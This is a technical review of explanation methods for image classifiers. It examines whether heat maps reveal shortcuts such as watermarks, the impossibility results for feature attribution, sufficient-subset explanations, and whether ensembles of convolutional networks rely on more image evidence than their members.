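In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to explain a network that distinguished horses from cars, and the heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark. Because the watermark was more common in one class, many researchers took this as proof that heat maps can reveal shortcuts. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira et al., 2026) tested whether the map would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

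One experiment used small convolutional networks trained to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs. In the first version, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a clue to the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no clue. The third had no watermarks. The experiment used five different splits of the data, with five networks trained for each split and version.

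The networks trained with the watermark as a clue used it. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained with the watermark on half of each class had an AUC of about 0.89 on every test set.

Clark and colleagues then made heat maps for the same test images with and without the watermark. For each map, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels. The watermark covered about 12% of the image, so a ratio of 2 means that it received about 24% of the total importance. They tested integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, Deconvolution (which projects a network's activity back onto the pixels) and Gradient SHAP (which averages gradients between the image and a reference image). They also applied an edge detector that involved no network.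 The average ratios for watermarked pictures of cats were:

| Method | Watermark was a clue | Watermark was no clue | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge detector | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Without the watermark, the ratios for the five methods were between 0.97 and 1.24. The watermark therefore stood out in the maps of every group of networks, most strongly for networks that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio across all the networks, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a clue or not explained only 2% or 3%. A researcher could not tell from a highlighted watermark whether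 the network had learned the shortcut.

In another experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed the numbers that encode brightness, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. But in the maps from Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of the watermarked area instead of raising it. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for the networks trained with watermarks. These results therefore depended on an arbitrary choice of encoding.

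They found a similar pattern with the brightness of whole pictures. In one version of a set of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. The AUC of networks trained on this version fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness was no longer a clue, which showed that they relied heavily on it. But four of the five methods gave more importance to brightness in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whatever the network had learned. The exception was Deconvolution, which responded to both brightening and darkening only in the networks for which brightness had been a clue.

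Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend mainly on salience, meaning how strongly something stands out in the picture. Some of the highlighting may still be correct, because a network may respond to a watermark it has never seen, or use a familiar one to work out what lies beneath it, even if the watermark contains no information about the label. The AUC figures are for whole test sets, so they don't show how much the watermark changed the output for each image. The study also used one simple type of network with the methods' default settings, and did not test Grad-CAM.

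Even so, the results weaken a common argument for trusting heat maps, that they mark the object a person would look at. Clark and colleagues point out that brain lesions in scans and cancerous cells under a microscope often stand out from the tissue around them. A map that only follows brightness or contrast would mark them whether or not the network used them. To tell whether a map shows what the network used or just what stands out, researchers need images in which the useful feature is hard to see and something irrelevant stands out.

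### What attribution scores cannot establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some widely used methods can be no better than guessing at showing how a model responds to changes. Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which credits each feature with its average effect across combinations of the other features. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for a set of reference inputs:

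$$\sum_j \phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

It is linear if, whenever the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

The reason for the failure is easiest to see with a single feature and a single reference value $b$, where completeness requires the score to equal $f(x)-f(b)$. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and the reference is 0. One model outputs 0 at every brightness. Another also outputs 0 at brightness 0, but its output falls to −1 at 0.4 and then rises to 1 at 0.6, passing through 0 at 0.5. Both models give the pixel a score of 0, even though changing its brightness by 0.1 changes the second model's output by 1 and has no effect on the first.

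The general result rests on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and some of the reference inputs must lie outside the range of changes that researchers want to know about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any given behaviour near the image with linear behaviour elsewhere. Sufficiently large ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption.

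Under these assumptions, any rule that uses the score to decide whether the model responds to a feature obeys

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a response when there is one, and specificity is the probability of finding none when there is none. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so it reaches the same limit.

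This result describes the worst case, and networks trained on real data might be easier to explain, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of three image datasets, changing single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all predicted how the output would respond about as well as guessing. Changing single pixels is very different from hiding a whole region, though, so these experiments don't show that the methods would do equally badly when a region is hidden. The theorems also don't apply to Grad-CAM, because its scores don't add up to a difference in output, but that doesn't make it reliable.

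*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to ask about the model and then running it many times to find out. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit change in a feature, $n$ random trials within a distance $\delta$ detect a response of size $\varepsilon$ with a probability of

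$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, five trials give a probability of 92%. The number of trials needed rises steeply with the number of features. Ten pixels considered together need about 20,000 trials for a probability above 90%.

### What a single map supports

A heat map shows only which regions a particular method gave high values, but it can suggest which regions to test. Suppose a model is 90% confident that an X-ray shows pneumonia, and its confidence falls to 40% when researchers hide the highlighted area. If hiding an area of the same size and shape elsewhere in the lung lowers it only to 85%, and the results are similar when the hidden areas are filled in other ways, the researchers can conclude that this prediction depends on the highlighted area. If hiding the other area lowers it to 45%, most of the fall probably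 comes from the masking itself rather than from losing what the highlighted area showed.

Such a result applies to the hidden area as a whole, so the width of the map needs its own test. Suppose the map covers 40% of the image and its brightest quarter covers 10%. If hiding that quarter lowers the confidence to 40%, but hiding only the rest of the map leaves it at 89%, there is no sign that the prediction needs the outer area. The third premise would then hold for the centre of the map but be unsupported for the rest.

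Even a map that passes these tests shows only where the relevant pixels are, not how the model uses them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives the example of a picture of a Siberian husky whose maps for "husky" and "transverse flute" can be essentially the same. Both maps could correctly mark the dog's face as affecting the scores without explaining why the face would suggest a flute.

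## What weighing more evidence can mean

Suppose researchers hide each part of an ensemble's highlighted area in turn and find that every part affects the prediction. The argument still needs its last two premises, that a larger area means more factors and that the ensemble weighs those factors together. Whether they hold depends on what "more evidence" means. For a classifier that identifies birds, it could mean any of the following:

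- More pixels influence the output. Changing almost any part of the picture alters the model's confidence.
- The system uses more distinct features somewhere. One member responds to the beak and another to the wing.
- The model needs more parts together. It is confident only when both the beak and the wing are visible.
- More alternative sets of parts each suffice. The model is confident when it sees either the beak or the wing.
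- More independent considerations enter the verdict. The beak and the wing each provide information that the other doesn't, and both can change the answer.

These senses can conflict. Covering the beak makes a model fail if it needs both parts, but not if it can use either one. Even a perfectly faithful heat map directly shows only how many pixels influence the output.

### Area and the number of factors

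Area is a poor guide to the number of factors, as the earlier examples of a cloudy lung and a cell nucleus showed. A classifier that checks only how blue a picture is uses one factor, but a faithful map for a picture of a clear sky covers the whole image. Another classifier might check a small bird's colour, texture and outline, which are three factors in the same 5% of the image.

Hiding the bird would remove its colour, texture and outline at once, so researchers can't count these factors by hiding regions. They would have to change each factor separately, for example by recolouring the bird without altering its texture or outline, and record the effect on the output. They would also have to decide beforehand what counts as one factor, because the network doesn't specify this.

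### Sufficient subsets

The other senses need a definition of what is enough for a prediction. Divide an image $x$ into parts, and let $x_S$ be the version in which only the parts in the set $S$ are visible and a filler replaces the rest. If $f$ is the model's confidence in a label and $\tau$ is a chosen threshold, $S$ is a sufficient subset when

$$f(x_S)\ge\tau\quad\text{and}\quad f(x_T)<\tau\ \text{ for every smaller set } T\subsetneq S.$$

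The parts in $S$ are enough on their own, and each of them is needed. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced this definition for models of text, images and DNA, usually with average values as the filler. A common variant drops the threshold and requires only that the model's top label stay the same. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses this variant on medical images.

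An image can have many sufficient subsets, and finding them all is rarely practical. Even a coarse 7-by-7 grid of patches has $2^{49}$ subsets, about 560 trillion, so researchers use approximate searches.

A sufficient subset doesn't show that the model ignores everything else. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives the example of a photograph that ResNet50 labels "ladybug". A small set of its pixels was enough for that label, but adding 10 or 20 more pixels from the photograph (the paper gives both figures) changed the label to "eft", a young newt. With the whole photograph visible, the label was "ladybug" again.

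Kelly and Chockler also define necessary subsets, whose removal changes the label while the rest of the image stays visible. The choice of definition greatly affects how much of an image a model seems to use. In their tests on three networks, the pixels sufficient for the label covered about 4% of the image on average, while a set that was both sufficient and necessary, and also reproduced the original confidence, covered about 53%.

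### Three classifiers with the same heat map

Three simple classifiers show how differently models can use the same parts. Each looks at the same four patches. One is confident only if it sees all four, another is confident if it sees at least one, and the last adds 0.25 to its confidence for each visible patch:

| | All needed | Any one enough | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence with 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 patches visible | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 |
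| Sufficient subsets, threshold 0.9 | one, of four patches | four, of one patch each | one, of four patches |
| Sufficient subsets, threshold 0.5 | one, of four patches | four, of one patch each | six, of two patches each |
| Fall in confidence when one patch is missing | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fewest patches to hide for a confidence below 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the classifiers in the first and last columns have the same sufficient subset, but removing one patch from it destroys one classifier's confidence and lowers the other's by only a quarter. Researchers therefore need to know both which subsets are sufficient and how confidence changes when a subset loses a patch.

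SHAP cannot distinguish any of the three. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, explain the rule in terms of joint effects. If $v(L)$ is the confidence when only the patches in $L$ are visible, the joint effect of a set $S$ and the Shapley value of patch $i$ are

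$$I(S)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(L),\qquad \phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{I(S)}{|S|}.$$

The joint effect of a set of patches is what the set adds beyond the effects of its smaller subsets. The Shapley value divides this effect equally among the patches in the set. In the classifier that needs all four patches, the only effect is a joint effect of 1 for the whole set, so each patch receives 1/4. In the weighted sum, each patch has an effect of 1/4 by itself, with no joint effects, so each patch again receives 1/4.

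In the classifier that accepts any one patch, each patch has an effect of 1 by itself. Each pair has a joint effect of −1, because seeing two patches gives a confidence of 1 and not 2. The corrections continue with +1 for each set of three and −1 for all four. Every patch belongs to three pairs and three sets of three, so its value is

$$1-\frac{3}{2}+\frac{3}{3}-\frac{1}{4}=\frac14.$$

Grad-CAM can also give identical maps. Suppose the network has one channel with four cells, one for each patch, each with an activity of 0.9. Smooth versions of the three rules are the product $a_1a_2a_3a_4$, the expression $1-(1-a_1)(1-a_2)(1-a_3)(1-a_4)$ and the average of the four activities. The gradient at every cell is 0.729 for the product, 0.001 for the second expression and 0.25 for the average. Grad-CAM multiplies each activity by the rule's gradient, and rescaling then turns all three maps into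 grids of ones, which cover the whole image at any threshold below 1.

Hiding one patch at a time reveals the classifier that accepts any patch, but its map is misleadingly blank. Three patches always remain, and each patch is enough by itself. The other two classifiers' maps are 1 everywhere and 0.25 everywhere, so they look identical after rescaling. For SHAP, the identical scores are a case of a general limit that Bilodeau and colleagues prove, and infinitely many pairs of models illustrate it.

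In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) name two of these patterns. A compositional model builds its confidence jointly from many parts, so losing one part lowers that confidence only a little. The weighted sum is the simplest case. A disjunctive model is confident given any one of several small combinations of parts, and in the extreme case any single patch is enough.

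A more realistic disjunctive classifier might accept either patches 1 and 2 or patches 3 and 4. Hiding patch 1 alone would not change its confidence, but hiding patches 1 and 3 would reduce it to zero. Each patch's Shapley value would still be 1/4. Real networks mix these patterns, and Jiang and colleagues find that the mixture varies with the architecture. According to *Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN* (2025), a fairly small set of "all of these" and "any of these" rules can closely match the outputs of most well-trained networks.

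### Alternatives that one map cannot show

A heat map assigns one number to each place, so it cannot show which places belong together and which can replace each other. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a photograph of a goldfinch. Two standard methods each produced one map of the bird. But the network, VGG, also recognised the goldfinch with high confidence when shown each of three other regions on its own, and a reader of those maps might have thought these regions unimportant.

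Shitole and colleagues divided each ImageNet test photograph into 49 patches and searched for subsets that were enough to keep at least 90% of the original confidence. For 80% of the images, they found a subset of ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the picture. They report an average of about two non-overlapping subsets per image, but their breakdown suggests a figure nearer 1.2, because it gives only one subset for 79% of images.

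They propose showing several subsets in a diagram, with the confidence that remains after removing each patch. To test the diagram, they asked 60 students which of two partly covered photographs the network would classify more confidently. Students with the diagram answered 8.6 of 10 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM maps and 5.4 for those with another kind of heat map. Guessing would give 5, so the heat maps gave almost no help. The diagram had an advantage because it included confidences for partly covered images, which is close to what the questions asked. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later review by the same group, suggests that the heat maps may have misled people into concentrating on a single explanation.

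In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) object that Shitole and colleagues accept regions for which another label scores higher. With the 90% threshold, another label scored higher for only about 6% of the regions found for ResNet50 on ImageNet. Chockler and colleagues required the top label to stay the same and used a more flexible search. They found at least two non-overlapping subsets for 48% of the images, so alternatives are common under the stricter rule too.

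But more alternatives don't necessarily mean better evidence. Chockler and colleagues found three sufficient subsets in a photograph labelled "racket". Two included part of the racket, but the third was part of the player's shorts, and ResNet50's confidence was slightly higher for the shorts (0.25) than for either of the others (0.23).

The number of alternative sufficient subsets is also a poor measure of how many factors a classifier uses. Chockler and colleagues describe a classifier that uses one factor, the amount of green in an image. It checks whether at least half of the patches are green, rounding down if the number of patches is odd. If an entirely green image has four patches, any two are sufficient, which makes six subsets. If it has 49 patches, any 24 are sufficient, which makes about 63 trillion.

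### What averaging adds

When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, hiding a region changes the ensemble's output by the average of the changes in its members' outputs. If only one of five equally weighted members responds to a region, and hiding it lowers that member's probability by 0.5, the ensemble's probability falls by 0.1. The ensemble therefore depends on every region and feature that any member depends on, unless the effects cancel.

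An ensemble therefore almost always uses more features than a single member, provided the members differ at all. But using more features doesn't necessarily make it better. Adding a network that responded only to a watermark would give the ensemble another feature and another region, and probably make it worse.

Whether an ensemble needs more parts together than its members do depends on the confidence threshold and on whether the members use different parts. Suppose each of four members uses a different patch and has a confidence of 1 if that patch is visible and 0 otherwise. Their average is the weighted sum in the table. At a threshold of 0.9, each member needs one patch and the ensemble needs all four. At a threshold of 0.5, the ensemble needs any two. If all the members used the same patch, the ensemble would need only that patch at either threshold.

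An average of probabilities can reach the threshold only if at least one member does. The ensemble's smallest sufficient subset therefore can't be smaller than the smallest one among its members, although it can be smaller than a typical member's. Averaging logits removes this limit when there are more than two classes, because the ensemble can then reach the threshold on a subset where no member does. Suppose that for a single patch, one member gives logits of 2 for goldfinch, 2 for canary and −10 for lemon, while another gives 2, −10 and 2. Each member gives goldfinch a probability of 0.5. The averaged logits are 2, −4 and −4, which give goldfinch a probability of 0.995.

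A theory of why ensembles work supports two of the five senses (more features in use and more alternatives). In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) point out that a network can recognise a car by its headlights, wheels or windows, and that a picture may lack one of these. In their simplified example, each class has two features. Both appear in 80% of its images, and each appears without the other in 10%. A network quickly learns one feature, which is enough to classify 90% of the training images, and memorises the rest, so its test accuracy is 90%. Networks with different random starts learn different features, so a large enough ensemble has members for both and can classify all the images.

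In this example, the ensemble benefits because it can use one feature when the other is missing. When both are present, either is enough to identify the car, so the ensemble doesn't need to weigh them against each other. An attention map that highlights both headlights and wheels in an ordinary picture of a car would look the same whether the ensemble weighs the two together or could rely on either alone.

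Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the idea without heat maps. They trained new networks to classify CIFAR-100 images using the channels from a middle layer of an existing network. In one set of tests, using an eighth of the channels lowered a single network's accuracy from 76.1% to 70.8%, but an ensemble's only from 80.3% to 78.8%. This suggests that the channels contain several alternative sets of useful features and that ensembles can combine them. But channels don't correspond to regions of the picture, so the extra features could lie in the same part of it.

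### Why ten regions may count as one piece of evidence

Evidence accumulates only if each new cue adds information that the others don't already provide. Suppose a cue is three times as likely in a picture of a bird as in any other picture. Ten such cues that are independent within each class multiply the odds of "bird" by $3^{10}$, or 59,049. If the ten cues are patches of the same blue sky and always appear together, they multiply the odds by only 3. A classifier that treated them as independent would overestimate the odds by a factor of 19,683.

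Most cases lie between these extremes. Suppose $n$ cues are equally reliable estimates of the same quantity, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. By the formula for averaged errors given earlier for an ensemble's members, their average is as accurate as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent cues. Ten cues with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and ten with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1.1. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number would be worth no more than two.

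A heat map can't show whether the patches it marks are correlated, because it describes one image and correlation is a pattern across many. If a network averages the brightness of ten patches, every patch affects its output, so a faithful map should mark all ten, whether their brightness varies independently or all follows the camera's exposure.

Hiding patches doesn't reveal the correlation either. Chockler and colleagues treat pixels as causally independent because covering a cat's ear doesn't change the pixels of its eye. This assumption is reasonable for finding sufficient subsets, but it doesn't make the ear and the eye independent evidence. A fox with catlike ears may well have catlike eyes, so a classifier misled by one is likely to be misled by the other.

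*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) makes a claim about ensembles that has the same problem. Carter and colleagues found that ensembles have larger sufficient subsets than their members, and that a subset sufficient for one network is rarely sufficient for another. They infer that different networks rely on "different independent signals", and suggest that an ensemble needs several of these at once. The larger subsets support the idea that an ensemble needs more parts together, at least at the thresholds they used, but the results don't show that the signals are independent. Two separately trained networks could use different pixels from the same sky, so that neither network's subset is sufficient for the other even though both subsets contain the same information.

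To test whether an ensemble's members rely on separate evidence, researchers could measure how strongly their errors correlate across images with the same label. They could also alter one cue at a time, such as by replacing the sky behind a bird, and record which members' outputs change. If all five members of an ensemble changed their answers when only the sky changed, their agreement on the original picture would be little stronger evidence than one member's answer, even if they had used many different patches of sky.

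Independent cues must also be able to affect the ensemble's decision. If one member has 5% of the total weight and the others together give "bird" an average probability of 0.9 for a picture, the ensemble's probability stays between 0.855 and 0.905 whatever that member outputs. The member can change the confidence slightly but can't change the label for that picture, even if it is the only one that detects a new cue.

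## Whether ensembles rely on more of the image

An ensemble may still rely on more of the image than a single network does. Carter and colleagues tested this without heat maps in their study of "overinterpretation", their term for a classifier's confidence in patterns that mean nothing to people. They compared ensembles and single networks by their sufficient subsets, the minimal sets of pixels that keep confidence above a threshold.

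### Sufficient subsets on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as ships and birds. Carter and colleagues trained five networks of each of three architectures (ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16), using different random starting weights. The five networks of each architecture formed one ensemble, and a fourth ensemble combined all 15. Each ensemble averaged its members' logits.

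They found a sufficient subset using backward selection. This procedure tries hiding each remaining pixel in turn, replacing it with the average value over all images, and then permanently hides the one whose loss lowers the confidence least. It repeats this until the whole image is hidden. Then it restores the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one hidden, until the confidence reaches the threshold. An image of 1,024 pixels requires 1,024 + 1,023 + … + 1 = 524,800 runs of the model. Because the procedure chooses one pixel at a time, it can miss a smaller sufficient subset.

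With a threshold of 0.99, the single networks needed only 2.2% to 2.5% of the image on average, or 22 to 26 pixels. Even with 5% of the pixels left, four human participants recognised only 19.2% of the images, compared with 68.2% when 50% were left. Carter and colleagues therefore treat a larger sufficient subset as a sign that a model relies on more meaningful content.

The ensembles had larger sufficient subsets than their members. The paper plots subset size against the threshold but gives no numbers for the ensembles, so the exact difference in size is unclear. In its example pictures, the ensemble's subset draws on those of its individual members. The ensembles were also more accurate. The five ResNet18 networks averaged 95.17%, and their ensemble reached 96.07%.

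In another experiment, Carter and colleagues kept only the 5% of each test image's pixels that backward selection had hidden last for one ResNet18. That network classified these nearly blank images with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, reached 25.8%, a ResNet20 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. Guessing would give 10%. Based on this result, they conjecture that an ensemble needs several independently trained detectors to respond at once, which they think explains both the higher accuracy and the larger subsets. They did not test this conjecture separately.

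Carter and colleagues also got larger sufficient subsets from single networks, by training and testing them on images with a random 20% of the pixels missing. This lowered ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary test images from 95.17% to 94.15%, but raised it from 75.08% to 80.35% on images with blur, noise and other damage. The ensemble of five ordinary ResNet18 networks reached 77.00% on the damaged images.

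### Evidence in the picture or quirks of one network

Another possible reason one network's subsets transfer poorly to other networks is that backward selection looks for whatever pixels keep a particular network confident. A nearly blank image is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the network's response to one may be partly accidental. The networks were on average 1 to 4 percentage points more confident in the 5% subsets than in the full images, which suggests that the search finds such accidental responses.

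A second network would not share these quirks, so averaging five networks would weaken them, and the search would have to keep more pixels for the ensemble. The larger subset would then show that a few stray pixels are less likely to mislead an ensemble, but not that the ensemble weighs more evidence in an ordinary photograph.

Carter and colleagues argue that the subsets contain real patterns, because new networks trained only on 5% subsets could classify the subsets of new images. ResNet18 networks trained this way were 94.96% accurate. But some of their other results suggest that the choice of pixels itself reveals the class. ResNet20 networks trained on full images were 92.52% accurate, while those trained on subsets chosen by a ResNet18 reached 94.88%, close to the ResNet18's own accuracy. A 5% subset is unlikely to contain more information about the object than the full image. More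 likely, the new networks learned to recognise which class prediction the pixels had been chosen to preserve.

Even a random 5% of the pixels contains some real information, since networks trained on such subsets were 50% to 54% accurate. But these results do not show how much of the gap between ensembles and their members comes from evidence in the image and how much from quirks that averaging removes.

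### The effect of the confidence threshold

The size of a sufficient subset also depends on the scale of the model's logits. Suppose there are two classes, and an ensemble has five members that each look at a different patch. A member gives the correct class a logit of 10 if its patch is visible and 0 otherwise, and it always gives the wrong class 0. With its patch visible, each member is more than 99.99% confident. If $k$ patches are visible, the average logit is $10k/5$, so the ensemble's confidence is

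$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2k}}.$$

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes the confidence but never the label. The table gives the ensemble's confidence at three scales:

| Patches visible | Logits halved | Original logits | Logits multiplied by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.98 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
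| 5 | 0.993 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

To reach a threshold of 0.99, the ensemble needs three patches at the original logit scale, five if the logits are halved, and one if they are multiplied by 2.5. Each member needs only one patch at each scale. The result at the original scale fits the conjecture, since three detectors must respond at once. But multiplying the logits by 2.5 removes the difference between the ensemble and its members without changing any label or how any member uses the image.

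When Carter and colleagues compared the subsets of correctly and incorrectly classified images, they looked at each model separately and drew "no conclusions between models", because the models were uncalibrated, meaning that their confidence did not match how often they were right. The same caution applies to their comparison of ensembles with single networks, which is also a comparison between models.

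In a supplement, they calibrated one network of each architecture by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number. They chose the number on half of the test images and checked the calibration on the other half. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The subset sizes are for a threshold of 0.99 and include only images that the network classified with at least that confidence:

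| Network | Calibration error | Average subset | Images included |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, before | 3.91% | 2.36% | 7,829 |
| ResNet20, after | 0.91% | 2.94% | 5,805 |
| ResNet18, before | 2.49% | 2.53% | 8,596 |
| ResNet18, after | 1.00% | 3.54% | 5,934 |
| VGG16, before | 4.95% | 2.18% | 9,048 |
| VGG16, after | 1.56% | 8.26% | 23 |

Calibration increased the average subset size by about 25% for ResNet20 and 40% for ResNet18. The much larger increase for VGG16 means little because only 23 of 10,000 images still met the threshold. Carter and colleagues report no results for a calibrated ensemble. Calibrating the members would probably narrow the gap, since their subsets would grow, but calibrating the ensemble could make its subsets larger or smaller. The gap might survive calibration, but the published figures can't show whether it would.

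Temperature scaling also adjusts confidence on complete photographs, so it doesn't guarantee that a network's confidence will be accurate when 95% of the picture is missing, as it is when researchers measure sufficient subsets.

### A rule without a threshold

Requiring only the same top label, as one variant of the definition does, avoids the problem of scale. In the example with five patches, one visible patch is then enough for the ensemble at every scale, as it is for each member.

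*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) applied this rule to 15 networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Its search tool, ReX, covers combinations of large blocks of the image, divides the blocks that preserve the label into smaller ones, and repeats this from different random starting divisions. It then ranks the pixels by how much they contribute to the label and restores them in that order until the network gives the original label again. The networks included large recent ones, but none was an ensemble.

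Their results cast doubt on the idea that a larger sufficient subset is a good sign. The three Inception networks needed 23% to 25% of the image on average, while the three ConvNeXt V2 networks needed only 5% to 8% and were more accurate. All 15 networks also needed more of the image when they were wrong than when they were right. The large version of ConvNeXt V2, for example, needed an average of 12.2% when wrong and 7.5% when right. Carter and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where misclassified images had smaller subsets at every threshold. The results may differ because Carter and colleagues included only mistakes that a network made with high confidence.

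The search method also has a large effect on how much of an image a network appears to need. For Inception v3, Carter and colleagues found that 9.1% of an ImageNet photograph was enough on average for 90% confidence, whereas Kelly and colleagues needed about 24% just to preserve the label. Carter and colleagues could pick scattered pixels, and they used only photographs that the network classified confidently. A fair comparison between an ensemble and its members would have to use the same search and the same photographs for both.

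Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of ensembles with their members on networks from 2025 or 2026. The evidence about ensembles' sufficient subsets comes from small photographs and older convolutional networks, except for a three-model average in Jiang and colleagues' study of architectures.

### Why members may learn different features

The car example in the previous section is simplified from Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view theory, which explains why a network that could learn both the wheels and the headlights often learns only one.

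In the theory, an image is a set of patches, and each feature is a pattern unrelated to the others. In a small share $\mu$ of images, one of the correct class's two features is almost missing. The patches also contain random noise and weak traces of other classes' features. For instance, a car's headlights may look slightly like a cat's eyes.

Which feature a network learns depends on its random starting weights, because training quickly widens a small initial lead. In the theory, the output of a filter with a weak response $z$ is proportional to $z^4$, so the gradient that strengthens the filter is proportional to $z^3$. If a filter starts out responding twice as strongly to wheels as to headlights, training initially pushes it towards wheels eight times as hard.

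Training then slows before the network has learned the other feature. Under the usual training rule, each image changes the weights in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. An image with $p=0.5$ therefore has 500 times as much influence as one with $p=0.999$. Once the network can recognise cars by their wheels, most car pictures have little further effect, even if they also show headlights. There are too few pictures without visible wheels for the network to learn about headlights, so it memorises the noise in those pictures instead.

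Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a single two-layer network trained on such data classifies every training image correctly but has a test error between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$. An ensemble with enough members has a test error of at most $0.001\mu$. If one feature is missing from 1% of images ($\mu = 0.01$), a single network misclassifies about 0.5% of new images and the ensemble at most 0.001%.

A few members can be enough. If each network is equally likely to learn either feature, the chance that all $M$ networks miss a particular one is $2^{-M}$, or about 3% for five networks and 0.1% for ten.

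In this theory, an ensemble that uses more features also uses more of the image, but only because Allen-Zhu and Li place the features in separate patches. In a real photograph, one member could learn the colour of a headlight and another its outline, so the ensemble would use more features without using more of the image. The proof shows that ensembles can use more of the image, but experiments are needed to find out whether real ones do.

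### Experiments on the theory

Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten ResNet-28-2 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The networks averaged 76.4% accuracy, and their ensemble reached 81.1%. When they trained the sum of the ten networks as one model, it reached only 73.2%. The gain therefore came from training the members separately rather than from the larger number of weights. This fits the theory, because joint training does little to make the model learn headlights once any of its parts can recognise the wheels.

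Whether ensembles improved accuracy also depended on the structure of the data. They were generally no more accurate than single networks on artificial inputs drawn from normal distributions, which lack the alternative features that the theory assumes.

In an accompanying article, Microsoft Research doubts that the gain comes from averaging away random errors, because 100 networks are typically no better than ten. But averaging correlated errors would also give little improvement beyond ten networks, even if all the networks used the same features. By the earlier formula for averaged predictions, if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the averaged error is $0.55\,\sigma^2$ with ten networks and $0.505\,\sigma^2$ with 100, so almost all of the benefit would come from the first ten.

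Allen-Zhu and Li also show heat maps for ten networks, which highlight different parts of a car. These maps can't show whether the networks use different parts, for the same reasons as other heat maps. Their experiments with the channels of a middle layer are better evidence. As the previous section described, the ensemble lost much less accuracy than a single network when the new networks could use only an eighth of the channels. However, when the researchers kept all the channels but averaged them in groups of eight, the ensemble lost 4.0 percentage points, almost as many as a single network (4.5). The ensemble's advantage thus depended on how the researchers reduced the information.

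Another experiment suggests that a single network can learn much of what an ensemble uses. In knowledge distillation, researchers train one network to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities instead of the plain labels. If the ensemble assigns a picture 90% car and 10% cat because the headlights resemble a cat's eyes, the new network has to detect the headlights to give the same answer. The distilled network reached 79.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, closing more than half of the gap between a single network and the ensemble.

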